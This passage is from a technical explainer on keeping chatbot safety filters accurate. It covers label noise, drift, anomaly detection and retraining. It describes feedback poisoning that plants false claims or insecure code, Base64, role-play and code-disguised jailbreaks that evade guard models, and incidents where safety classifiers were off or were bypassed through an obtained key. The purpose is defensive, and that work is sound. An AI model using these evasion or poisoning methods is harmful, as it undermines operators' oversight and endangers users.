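In SafetyMix, without filtering, trolls who consistently reversed their labels raised the error rate to 31%, while trolls who labeled at random raised it only to 16%. This happened because each message had a label from only one user, and ordinary training treats that label as correct. A reversed label is then worse than a random one, which is right half the time.

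The rater-effects model can sort messages into two groups, but it can't tell which group is unsafe, because honest users and perfectly consistent trolls produce the same pattern. Ilagan assumes that the larger group is safe, which is reasonable for a random sample of chatbot responses but risky for reported ones. If most of the reported messages were unsafe, the method would reverse all its labels. Crowdworkers judged that 54% of the responses BlenderBot users marked inappropriate were bad.

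It also needs several ratings of each message, but a private chatbot response usually has only one reader. Showing it to other users would raise privacy problems, as Ilagan acknowledges. The method therefore seems better suited to checking paid annotators than to cleaning up user reports.

### Poisoning through feedback

A malicious user may want to change how a model handles one subject. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Hypnosis* by training small open chatbots on users' upvotes and downvotes. They found that one user with no special access could change the model's behaviour for everyone, for example by making it favour a false claim or less secure code. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely moved, so an operator could easily miss the change.

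The attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious votes, not their share of the total. Adding many more honest votes gave little protection, which undermines the common assumption that a large user base dilutes a few bad actors. False claims were much harder to plant when the model had to write its own answer instead of choosing between two options, but the insecure code still appeared in 60% of the solutions it wrote. Commercial systems may have defences that the researchers couldn't test.

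These experiments changed chatbots rather than filters, but an operator that trained a tagger directly on reports would give attackers a similar opportunity. They could report harmless responses that mention a group they dislike until the tagger began to flag the group's name. Limiting the number of examples from each user, as Uber does for each source, would make this harder, though an attacker can open more accounts.

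### A report should start a review

User reports are usually used to select responses for review, and the labels come from that review. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that automated systems and a trained team review the reports the company receives. At Sangfor, staff confirm a new problem before the company generates training examples from it.

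Reviewing user reports can take much less work than searching the log. In the earlier example, 500,000 responses included 50 about self-harm that all scored near zero, and annotators had to label about 9,800 random responses to find one. If users reported 0.1% of all responses, as they did with BlenderBot, reviewers would have about 500 reports to read, which would take about four hours at 30 seconds each. If the reports included 4% of the 50 missed responses, reviewers would find two. The number could easily be lower for self-harm, since some users will have wanted the answer they got.

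The reviewer should check the response against the whole taxonomy, not only the reason the user chose, to fill in the missing labels. This also makes mistaken reports useful, because a response that offended someone but didn't break the policy is a good training example of a safe response.

Language models may be unreliable reviewers of user reports. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to improve responses that users had complained about in real conversations, with and without showing them the complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. A smaller one went from 26% to 53%. When only the version written with the complaint fixed the problem, another model that compared the two versions chose the corrected one in just 34% of cases for versions written by the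 large model and 54% for those written by the smaller one.

The figures for real conversations are uncertain because a model also judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a person's. The researchers got firmer results by planting errors in responses. A model that compared a corrected response with an uncorrected one chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, but 72.2% when it had needed a hint. All these tests concerned the quality of answers, not harm. If the same pattern holds for harm, a model is most likely to dismiss reports of problems it can't detect by itself, and operators need those reports most.

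This may also help explain why studies disagree about the value of feedback. Liu and colleagues used complaints to write better training responses, and the method helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such tests underrate feedback because the models used as judges miss the improvement.

Not every sincere complaint should change a system for everyone. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, a model classified only 47.9% of complaints as applying to all users who asked the same question. The rest reflected personal needs, such as when a user wanted a vegan recipe but hadn't said so. Reports of harm raise the same problem when a user objects to something the policy allows. A person who knows the policy is best placed to decide whether the response broke it or the policy needs to change.

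## Why does a filter go out of date, and how can its operators tell?

A filter can become less accurate even if nobody modifies it, because the traffic, the chatbot and the policy keep changing. Drift is any such change that reduces accuracy. Operators can easily overlook it, since a toxic response the filter misses produces no flag and users rarely report it.

### Five causes of drift

Some changes affect only which texts reach the filter. The old training labels are still right, and the operator just needs new examples. Other changes alter the correct label for a text, which engineers call concept drift. Some old examples then have the wrong label, and annotators have to relabel them.

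| Cause | Does the traffic change? | Does the correct label for a text change? |
|---|---|---|
| New wording for an old harm | yes | no |
| New harm in ordinary wording | yes | only if the taxonomy didn't cover it |
| Change in prevalence | yes, but only the proportions | no |
| Changed policy | no | yes |
| New version of the chatbot | yes | no |

One example of new wording is a bomb-making request written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) disguised 100 harmful requests in three ways and tested them on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard. The filter caught 72% of the plain requests, 50% of those split into fragments for the chatbot to join, 20% of those hidden in computer code and 12% of those in Base64. These results are for requests; a response filter would have an easier job if the chatbot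 answered in plain English, but not if it replied in the same code.

New wording can also cause false alarms. Ming and colleagues took the guard model that Sangfor had in production in March 2026 and tested it on requests and exchanges framed as role play. The model caught 97.4% of the harmful ones but wrongly flagged 66.9% of the safe ones.

A new harm may not look unusual. A chatbot could explain how to join an illegal casino in the same friendly tone it uses for recipes. The Sangfor model caught only 42.6% of the texts that helped people gamble, a harm it wasn't trained on. If the taxonomy already had a label for illegal activity that covered the casino advice, the correct label hasn't changed, and the filter's training data just didn't include this kind of advice. If no label covered it, the operator has to add one, and some examples previously labeled "safe" now count as harmful.

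Prevalence can change when distressing news leads more people to talk to a chatbot about self-harm. In the earlier example, 300 of a million responses had the self-harm label, and a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate missed 30 of them. If the number of self-harm responses triples to 900, the filter misses 90. Its precision improves from 2.6% to 7.5%, and the number of flags rises by only about 5%, from 10,267 to 10,801. An operator who watched only precision and the number of flags could think little had happened.

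A policy change can immediately make a filter out of date, even if the traffic stays the same. For example, if an operator decides that plans for extremely low-calorie diets now count as self-harm, responses containing such plans that were correctly labelled safe before the change are now mislabelled. The operator doesn't need a detector to discover this kind of drift, because the operator caused it, but the people who write the policy have to tell those who maintain the filter.

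A new version of the chatbot can respond differently to the same questions. The old version might have refused with one stock sentence, while the new one explains at length which parts of a request are dangerous. Both refusals are safe, but the longer one contains more alarming words, so the filter may flag it by mistake.

### Does a new chatbot break its probe?

A new version of the chatbot causes an extra problem for a probe, a small classifier that takes the chatbot's hidden vectors as input. The new version may represent the same text with different vectors, so the probe's input can change even when the text and its label don't. A separate tagger such as Iris doesn't have this problem, because its weights stay the same when the chatbot changes.

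Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tried to measure how much such a change matters. They used 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic, rather than chatbot responses. A language model turned each comment into an embedding, the hidden vector at the last token scaled to length 1. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 7,000 of these vectors to separate toxic comments from safe ones, and kept 2,000 for testing.

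The experiment simulated an update to the language model, without actually updating it, by adding random noise to the test vectors, scaling them back to a length of 1 and running the same classifier on them. The noise level, σ, is the typical size of the random number added to each entry.

Without noise, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.85 and 0.90. It fell by less than 5% when the noise level σ was below 0.01, but at 0.028 it was 0.50, no better than guessing. More noise made little further difference.

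The classifier's confidence fell much less than its accuracy. Its average confidence went from 0.85 to 0.73, while its accuracy dropped to 51.7% on a test set where guessing would get 50%. Of the wrong verdicts, 72% had a confidence above 0.8. Monitoring average confidence alone would therefore have led an operator to underestimate the failure.

The formula for the raw score explains why. If ε is the noise added to the vector z, the new score is

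w · (z + ε) + b = (w · z + b) + w · ε

The extra term w · ε can push a score from strongly positive to strongly negative. This flips the label, but the sigmoid still gives a confident prediction because the new score is also far from zero.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that operators must retrain such classifiers with every model update, but their simulation is weak support for that. They describe noise of σ = 0.02 as turning a vector by about one degree, but their own equation implies a far larger turn. One of their models produces vectors with 896 entries. If such a vector has length 1, the noise added to it has length 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, and is nearly at right angles to it, so the vector turns by about 31 degrees. Even σ = 0.01, which did little damage, turns it by about 17 degrees, which suggests that the classifier was fairly robust.

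In another simulation, Sahoo and colleagues added the same fixed vector to every embedding, and they report that the ROC area again fell to around 0.50. This is hard to explain, because the ROC area depends only on the order of the raw scores, and adding the vector should raise or lower them all by about the same amount, leaving their order almost unchanged. The code may differ from the published equation.

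Toxic and safe comments were also harder to separate in a model trained to follow instructions than in one without that training. But the first model had 4 billion parameters and the second 0.6 billion, so the difference could be due to size instead.

According to the paper's appendix, real updates may produce a different kind of drift, and the size of that drift in production is unknown. The experiments didn't compare two real versions of a model or test whether retraining restored accuracy.

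The study better supports another of its recommendations, to test the classifier on labelled data after every update, because confidence alone may not reveal a failure. This test takes little work for a probe, since nothing has to be relabelled. The operator runs a few thousand old, labelled conversations through the new chatbot, collects the new hidden vectors and checks the probe's predictions against the existing labels. If the probe is still accurate, it can stay in use; otherwise, the same conversations can help retrain it.

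### When the tagger changes without notice

A company that rents its tagger can have the opposite problem, where the tagger changes while the traffic stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Jigsaw retrained Perspective API without publishing a log of changes or letting users stay on an old version. They accept that Jigsaw had good reason to update the model, since slurs and coded language evolve, but they object that users couldn't tell when it had been updated.

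Updating a toxicity filter can change its results substantially. A 2023 experiment used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a public toxicity ranking. A website with a fixed threshold might have seen its flags fall sharply and wrongly concluded that its users were writing fewer toxic comments.

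That experiment comes from *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). Perspective's maintainers had a discussion group for announcements, but they said there that they couldn't notify users of every update and that scores might change unannounced. The paper recommends that the ranking's organisers keep a fixed collection of texts as a control set and rescore it each time they add a model.

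A chatbot operator can run the tagger on the same few hundred responses every day. If their scores change, the tagger has changed. If only the scores on live traffic change, the cause is the users or the chatbot. This control set can't reveal new kinds of harm, because its texts stay the same.

### Watching the scores

The live scores are the easiest warning sign to monitor because the filter already produces them. An operator can compare this week's distribution with one from a period when people had checked the filter carefully. A sudden rise in fraud scores, for example, could mean a wave of phishing requests, or a new chatbot version that has started to warn people about phishing. The operator can't tell which from the scores alone, so someone has to read a sample of the responses.

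This method works poorly for harms that the tagger doesn't recognise. Suppose 97% of responses normally score below 0.1 on every label. A new harm then appears in 0.1% of responses, and the tagger scores all of these below 0.1 too. The share of low scores stays at about 97%, even though a million responses now include 1,000 harmful ones that the filter misses.

Some systems therefore look at the text itself and measure how much it differs from what the tagger was trained on.

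### Measuring how unfamiliar a text is

AdaptiveGuard, the system that Yang and colleagues built, is a small guard model that checks users' requests and also has an anomaly detector. It converts each request into a vector, f(x). The researchers calculated the average vector for the safe requests in the training data, μ_safe, and the average for the unsafe ones, μ_unsafe. The detector measures the distance from a new request to each average c with a formula called the Mahalanobis distance:

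d_c(x) = √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c))

Σ records how much the training vectors vary in each direction, so a difference counts for less in a direction where ordinary requests vary a lot. If the standard deviation is 3 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two vary independently, a gap of 6 counts as a distance of 2 in the first and 6 in the second. The detector reports an anomaly if the smaller of the distances d_safe and d_unsafe is above a threshold.

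The researchers also trained the model on some jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar text. On kinds of jailbreaks not included in training, the detector had 95.5% recall and 96.8% precision. Its precision would be lower in live traffic where jailbreaks are rarer than in the test.

Sangfor's distance score compares a conversation with individual training examples instead of two averages. A separate language model turns each conversation into an embedding that represents its meaning. Ming and colleagues then find the ten most similar training examples and calculate

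s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

where φ(x) is the conversation's embedding and x′ is each of the ten neighbours in turn. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a conversation whose neighbours have an average cosine of 0.62 gets a score of 0.38.

To choose the threshold, the researchers score every training example against the others and take the 99th percentile. About 1% of familiar traffic should exceed it, which is 10,000 conversations in a million. Reviewers couldn't read that many, so software clusters similar ones and sends reviewers only the clusters with at least 30 members. The reviewers decide whether each cluster is a new harm, a harmless change or noise. Once examples of a new harm are added to the training data, similar conversations have close neighbours there and should no longer exceed the threshold.

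The minimum of 30 saves reviewers a lot of reading, but it delays the discovery of rare harms. A harm that appears in only 20 conversations never reaches them. That may be acceptable for gambling advice but not for instructions for a nerve agent, where one conversation could do serious damage.

Sangfor doesn't rely on this score alone. Ming and colleagues write that customers discover most of the new harms that use ordinary wording, such as when a bank notices gambling requests getting through. The company learns about new jailbreaks from client feedback, its own attack exercises, research papers and security forums, because the researchers consider automatic detection of them unreliable. Their main results measure how well the filter works after retraining, not how often the distance score finds a harm before a customer does.

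### Why AdaptiveGuard missed misinformation

Ming and colleagues also ran AdaptiveGuard on six threats that Sangfor's filter had let through, including three jailbreak techniques and three new harms in ordinary wording. The detector raised no alert for two of the new harms, which were misinformation about territorial sovereignty and misinformation that could lead to physical injury. Since AdaptiveGuard updates itself only after an alert, it never learned either one.

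The detector measures whether a text is unusual, not whether it is harmful. A false claim about which country owns an island can have the same vocabulary, grammar and length as a true one, so its vector is probably close to the average for safe requests. Because the detector uses the smaller of the two distances, a claim close to the safe average triggers no alert, however harmful it is.

The detector's training may have made this worse. Its examples of unfamiliar text were jailbreaks, which often have a strange format, so it may have learned to detect unusual formats more than unfamiliar subject matter.

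The detector did react to the third new harm, gambling, so ordinary wording doesn't always prevent an alert. But across gambling and the three jailbreak techniques, it marked only 20–60% of the texts as anomalies. This is far below the 95.5% recall Yang and colleagues reported on their own test, which suggests that their result depended heavily on the kinds of jailbreak they chose. Sangfor's researchers had an interest in showing that a rival system was weaker, but they did let AdaptiveGuard train on every example of those four threats, including those it hadn't marked.

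Sangfor's score has a better chance of detecting misinformation because it compares meanings. If the training data contains nothing about territorial disputes, a conversation about one will be far from its nearest neighbours even if the wording is plain. The score should work less well if a new harm concerns a familiar subject. If a filter was trained on thousands of safe conversations about medicine, a response that recommends a dangerous dose would have close neighbours and might not seem new.

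### What random checks can rule out

Random checks of unflagged responses can reveal a new harm even when its subject is familiar and its wording is ordinary. The automatic signs might all miss such a harm. Operators also need these checks to estimate recall.

Ruling out rare failures takes a very large sample of unflagged responses. If reviewers read 10,000 and find none harmful, the 3/n limit for false-positive rates applies here too, so the operator can be 95% confident that no more than 0.03% of unflagged responses are harmful. For a chatbot that writes 10 million responses a day, that still allows up to 3,000 harmful responses a day.

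A random sample of unflagged responses can easily miss rare harms. If a new harm appeared in 0.017% of them, the rate of hateful threats among OpenAI's requests in 2022, a sample of 10,000 would have an 18% chance of containing no examples.

To lower the limit from 0.03% to 0.001%, reviewers would have to read 300,000 responses and find them all clean, which would take 2,500 hours at 30 seconds each. The calculation assumes they recognise every harmful response. If they recognise only 80%, the limit for 10,000 clean responses rises to nearly 0.04%. They may also overlook a harm that isn't in the taxonomy, so they need a way to record responses that seem dangerous but fit no label.

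Small samples also show trends poorly. If reviewers find one harmful response in 10,000 this month and three next month, the difference could easily be chance. A customer's complaint or an unusual cluster may reveal a rare harm much sooner.

### When the filter isn't running

All of these methods assume that the filter is running on the traffic. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its Risk Report that classifiers that block help with biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback on them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges in that period, or roughly 400,000 a day.

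The cause was a setting meant for internal use, not a weakness in the classifiers. The traffic carried this setting, which switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges, so reviewers received nothing from these platforms. Someone who looked only at the number of flags could not have told a platform with no filter from one where nobody did anything wrong.

Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything that people had written on the platforms in that period. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the models' safety. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world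 risk.

That is reassuring but not conclusive. The model searched what people had typed, so it could have missed a dangerous response to an innocent-looking question. It might also share blind spots with the models the contractors were using, since Anthropic made them all.

Retraining would not have helped here, because the classifiers were not running on the contractor platforms. Operators need separate checks for this, such as comparing the number of responses that each product or platform delivers with the number that the filter scores. On the contractor platforms, these classifiers would have scored none. Operators have to check each platform separately, because a gap on a small one would hardly change the company's total.

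Operators can also send a known harmful test message through every platform each day and confirm that the filter flags it. This test immediately reveals when a filter isn't running, but an out-of-date filter should still pass it, because it recognises old examples and fails on new ones.

Such checks cover only the routes an operator knows about. The Next Web also reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block content about biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip.

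The company wrote that the gap on its feedback platforms suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the right concern. He writes that if someone claimed to have got past Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had bypassed them entirely instead of finding a jailbreak. An operator who investigates a missed response should therefore first check whether the filter ever scored it.

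## How does a confirmed failure become a new version of the filter?

After reviewers confirm that a filter missed a harm or blocked safe text, the operator has to correct the mistake without causing new ones. Sangfor, the security company whose guard model let gambling advice through, has published an unusually detailed account of how it does this. Ming and colleagues follow the model through six updates between April and June 2026. The fourth update dealt with gambling.

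### From 30 examples to 4,000

Sangfor's security team starts each update by spending about two hours confirming the problem, collecting at least 30 real examples and writing a description of the harm. The gambling description covers coaching in betting strategy, practical help such as calculating odds, help with cheating, and encouragement to gamble. Under this description, a text is harmful if it promotes or assists gambling, but not if it merely discusses it. A warning about addiction is safe, even if it is full of betting terms.

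Ming and colleagues chose not to automate this step, partly because human confirmation makes it harder for an attacker to slip false examples into the training data.

Three language models then write about 4,000 texts in Chinese and English, half harmful and half safe. Using several models makes the texts more varied and gets around refusals any one model might give. Some texts are single requests and others include a response, so the results below cover both.

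For a new harm, every safe training text is on the same subject as the harmful texts and closely resembles them, but is harmless. One harmful example is a question about which of two staking systems is more scientific for a dice game. A safe example is a question about how banks can use data analysis to prevent illegal flows of money. If the safe texts were unrelated, such as recipes and emails, the model could do well in training by flagging anything about money or odds.

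A new jailbreak needs different examples because it presents a familiar harm in a new style. The language models rewrite existing harmful and safe requests in that style, covering ten categories of harm. Of the safe requests, 20–30% are near misses, which resemble harmful requests, and the rest are ordinary. Training on safe requests in the new style should teach the filter that role play, for example, isn't harmful in itself.

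Since generated texts can have the wrong label, a language model checks each one against rules based on the team's description. It looks for exempt academic or anti-gambling content among texts labelled harmful, and for betting guides disguised as neutral analysis among texts labelled safe. Texts that fail go back to be rewritten. Ming and colleagues don't give an error rate for the labels that pass. A mistake in the description could also get through this check, because the models that write the texts and the one that checks them all rely on it.

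### Why Sangfor doesn't train only on mistakes

Next, the live filter judges each text eight times, with some randomness. An example counts as hard if the filter gets it wrong even once, or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. Sangfor keeps every hard example and adds some easy ones. For each label y (harmful or safe), the number of easy examples it keeps is

min(ρ_y H_y, E_y)

where H_y is the number of hard examples with that label and E_y is the number of easy ones. The rate ρ_y is 0.5 for the label that the filter handles better and 0.25 for the other.

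The filter was worse at recognising harmful gambling texts than safe ones. Judging from the published totals, about 1,520 of the hard examples were harmful and about 560 were safe, so Sangfor added about 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy safe ones. The table compares this selection with the alternatives the researchers tested on gambling texts.

| Examples used | Number | Harmful texts caught | Safe texts flagged | F1 |
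|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the March version) | 0 | 42.6% | 17.8% | 52.4% |
| All | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.3% |
| Hard only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% | 90.1% |
| Hard plus easy, rates reversed | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% | 94.0% |
| Hard plus easy, Sangfor's rates | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% | 98.6% |

A filter trained only on hard examples wrongly flagged 35 of the 399 safe test texts, compared with six for one trained on Sangfor's selection. An operator who retrains only on the filter's mistakes will probably have a similar problem.

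It's less clear that selecting examples is better than using them all. The filter trained on Sangfor's selection caught seven more of the 357 harmful texts and wrongly flagged two fewer safe ones than the filter trained on every example, which could be chance. On role play, the two methods had almost identical F1 scores, at 98.4% and 98.5%. The published role-play F1 for training on hard examples alone is 89.4%, but the catch rate and false-positive rate beside it imply about 93.6%, so the loss on role play was probably smaller than reported.

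Selection reduces the amount of training data, but not by much so far. The March version was trained on about 200,000 records. If Sangfor still uses all of them, six full batches would add only 24,000 more.

### Retraining and the release test

Sangfor doesn't continue training the live filter. It goes back to the base language model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and trains a fresh copy on everything kept from every round. This takes about six hours on eight data-centre chips. Software then tests the new version on the latest problem and on all the earlier ones:

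- If F1 on the new problem is at least 95%, and no earlier problem has dropped by more than 5 points, Sangfor releases the new version.
- If F1 on the new problem is below 90%, the language models write new training texts.
- In all other cases, the new version gets a corrective round of reinforcement learning. It answers training examples repeatedly and loses points for mistakes, with a larger penalty for missing harm than for a false alarm.

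If a second attempt also fails, people take over.

Two of the six updates needed the corrective round. For role play, it raised F1 from 93.5% to 98.4% and improved the scores on every earlier problem. But it also lowered F1 from 73.2% to 68.7% on requests disguised as mathematics. Release tests can't cover threats the operator hasn't found yet, and Sangfor only added this jailbreak to the training data in the next update.

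The filter's F1 score on gambling rose from 52.4% for the March version to 60.0% just before the fourth update, then to 98.6% after it. Two updates later, the score was still 98.2%.

An update takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the corrective round, compared with 40 to 90 when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. Sangfor used to handle three or four new problems a month. In the first two months with the new process, it handled 14 out of 15. The exception was an attack in a language with little available text. The models that write Sangfor's training examples are weak in such languages, so the examples they wrote were poor.

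These are a company's results for its own product. The test sets also include texts that the live filter had let through or wrongly flagged, which makes the old version look worse than it would on ordinary traffic. Still, the gambling texts were hard for other filters too. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 63.2% on them, although its policy may define the harm differently. Ming and colleagues also repeated all six updates with three other base models, and each time F1 on gambling rose from below 48% to above 98%. They have published their test sets, so others can test new filters on them.

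The release rule is more lenient about false positives than it sounds. On the gambling test, a filter that caught every harmful text could wrongly flag 37 of the 399 safe ones (9.3%) and still have an F1 of 95%. On the test for false safety advice, which has only 56 safe texts, it could wrongly flag 13 (23%) and pass. A separate limit on the false-positive rate would prevent this.

The rule could also allow a slow decline, because it compares each version only with the one before. A score could fall from 98% to 93% and then to 88% without breaking the 5-point limit. That didn't happen at Sangfor, where scores on problems already solved stayed above 95%. But on OpenAI's 2022 test set, F1 fell from 77.8% to 73.8% in the gambling update before recovering to 76.8%. Comparing each new version with the best earlier score, as well as the latest one, would catch a gradual decline.

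### Why a filter forgets

Forgetting happens when a tagger becomes less accurate on old harms after training on new ones. If an operator trains a live tagger only on gambling texts, the loss function measures only mistakes on those texts, so nothing prevents weight changes that make the tagger worse at detecting hate.

Freezing the head that scores hate doesn't solve this if all the labels share a transformer. Training on gambling can still change the hidden vector that the transformer produces for a hateful response, and the hate score changes with it.

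Sangfor keeps old examples in the training data so that the model doesn't forget them, since forgetting would raise the loss. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) points out that full retraining takes a lot of computation and that the operator has to recheck everything the old version got right. Retraining Sangfor's small model takes a manageable six hours, but a tagger the size of Iris would probably take much longer.

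Full retraining also requires the operator to keep the old data, which conflicts with deleting private conversations promptly. If a policy change has made any of the old labels wrong, annotators have to correct them first, or retraining will teach the tagger the old policy again.

### Small add-on updates

AdaptiveGuard, the small guard model that updates itself when it detects unusual requests, leaves its original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The technique is called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the updated model uses

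W′ = W + BA

where W stays frozen and training changes only the much smaller matrices B and A. For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, W has 589,824 weights. With the setting that Yang and colleagues used, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they have 49,152 weights, or about 8% as many. The add-on has less freedom to change what the model does, which should limit forgetting.

AdaptiveGuard updates on one request at a time, and each step takes about 0.6 seconds. Across ten jailbreak types, it needed a median of two steps to reach its best detection rate, compared with four for Llama Guard updated in the same way, though some types took up to 38 steps. These tests covered only requests, each labeled either safe or unsafe.

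The researchers measured forgetting by testing the updated model on 954 ordinary requests, 640 of them unsafe. The median F1 was 85.2% with the add-on and 80.0% when they updated all the weights. They conclude that the add-on preserves old knowledge better.

A simpler explanation for the 80.0% may be that the model learned to call nearly everything unsafe, because every request used for these updates was a jailbreak. A model that flagged all 954 requests would have an F1 of 80.3%. Updating all the weights gave almost the same score for every jailbreak type, along with perfect detection of the jailbreaks. The add-on seems to have prevented this, but including some safe requests might have prevented it too.

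Yang and colleagues also updated one model on all ten jailbreak types in turn, and it caught every test request. However, they seem to have tested each type right after training on it, so the result doesn't show whether the model still recognised the first type after learning the tenth.

In Sangfor's tests, the add-on method was less accurate than full retraining, though it finished sooner for some problems. On gambling, AdaptiveGuard reached an F1 of 86.4%, about 12 points below Sangfor's own filter.

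Fast updates carry another risk when no person approves them. Yang and colleagues trained only on requests they already knew were jailbreaks. A live system might also react to harmless requests written in an unusual style, and a few automatic updates could teach the system to block them.

### Learning from a single example

The idea of responding to jailbreaks quickly, instead of trying to build a filter that resists them all, is a little older. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Rapid Response* on six attack families, including Crescendo and Skeleton Key. They assumed the operator had seen just one successful example from each family. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variants of each example, and the researchers retrained Llama Guard 2 on these and harmless requests.

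Retraining cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack by 99.6% on average, and that of modified versions by 93.6%. Much of this reduction came from the generated variants. An average of 12% of attacks succeeded after retraining without them, compared with about 1.3% after retraining with the full number of variants.

A retrained filter can appear to improve just because it flags more of everything. To guard against this, Peng and colleagues reset the threshold to keep the refusal rate on harmless requests at its earlier level. Refusals still rose slightly in their tests. They didn't measure whether the filter still caught ordinary harmful requests, so the study gives little evidence about forgetting.

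They also warn that this approach suits harms where a single failure does limited damage, because some attacks succeed before the operator responds.

### Fixing one kind of error can cause another

Two updates to the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, shifted the balance of errors in opposite directions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

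The other update dealt with false alarms. At launch, Anthropic blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, created training data to match the new rules, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology questions sent to the less capable model fell by about 85%.

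Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research that could be misused. It doesn't publish the catch rates before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether reducing false alarms led to more misses. It also gives no figure for the extra false alarms from the cybersecurity update. Operators should measure both false alarms and misses, whichever they set out to reduce.

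### Testing every label

Sangfor's filter assigns a category to each harmful text, but the release test scores only the overall verdict. A multi-label tagger needs a test that also scores the labels, because it can correctly flag a text as harmful and still give it the wrong labels. In *Triaging Threats*, a version of Llama Guard 2 retrained on the study's own categories had an F1 of 90.6% for telling harmful texts from safe ones, but its average F1 across the separate categories was 69.0%.

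Averages can also hide forgetting. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) measures it separately for each dataset as

change = (new F1 − old F1) / old F1

In the second phase of training one small classifier, average F1 across the datasets rose from 77.4% to 78.3% between the first and last saved versions, but F1 for toxicity fell from 30.3% to 28.7%. That is a 5.3% loss by this formula, while Sangfor's rule would allow it because the drop is only 1.6 points. A relative limit is stricter than a limit in points for labels whose F1 is already low.

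A regression test checks that a new version still does what the old one did. For a tagger, each label needs its own fixed set of harmful texts and safe texts that resemble them. Small changes in the results can be due to chance. Suppose the old version catches 180 of 200 self-harm responses and the new one catches 174. The new version misses ten that the old one caught and catches four that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the new one would happen about 9% of the time.

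With 14 labels, the chance that at least one looks this much worse is about 73%, assuming the results are independent. Blocking a release after every such drop would stop many good updates. The operator can learn more by reading the ten new misses. If eight of them mention medication, the update has probably made the filter worse on that topic, and the operator can collect more examples to confirm it.

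Some of the confirmed failures should go into these tests and stay out of training, so that the new version can't pass by memorizing them. Sangfor keeps the 30 or more examples that start each update separate from the texts it uses to test that update. Yang and colleagues likewise set aside 50 requests of each jailbreak type.

Examples from another source are a harder test. Ming and colleagues recreated or borrowed three sets of published jailbreaks that Sangfor hadn't used for training, and the final version had an F1 of 92.4% to 97.1% on them. These sets contain no safe texts, which inflates F1. The scores correspond to catching about 86% to 94% of the attacks.

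Operators can also run a new version on past traffic and have people judge the results, which the food-delivery company DoorDash calls backtesting. DoorDash's safety system checks messages between customers and couriers, not chatbot responses, but the same method would work for a chatbot. In the 2026 talk *SafeChat*, Pereira recommends about 1,000 examples per test. When DoorDash asked people to judge more, they became careless and "would just answer with anything".

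DoorDash's message classifier is on its ninth version. Bruna Pereira, who leads the team, says she last retrained it after safety staff reported abusive messages written with abbreviations. The classifier had marked them as safe, so they never reached the larger language model that checks suspicious messages. The team had to find more messages like these before it could retrain the classifier.

Pereira's *After It Works* describes a way to retrain the classifier using the larger model's judgements as labels. This is cheaper than human labelling, but it probably wouldn't fix a failure like the one with abbreviations unless the larger model also judged a random sample of cleared messages.

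### Trial runs on live traffic

A new version of the filter can pass every test on stored examples and still fail on live traffic. Operators can check for this safely by running it in shadow mode, where it scores live traffic while the old version continues to make the decisions.

Reviewers can concentrate on the responses where the two versions disagree. Suppose both score the same million responses, with these invented results:

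| Flagged by | Responses | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version only | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| Old version only | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Both | 900 | not checked | not checked |

Reviewers compare the two versions by reading the 350 responses that only one of them flagged. Of the 250 flagged only by the new version, 200 were harmful, compared with 20 of the 100 flagged only by the old version. The rest were false alarms, so the new version catches 180 more harmful responses and raises 30 fewer false alarms (50 versus 80). Reviewers don't need to check the 900 responses that both versions flagged, because those don't affect the comparison. Finding harm that both versions miss still takes random checks.

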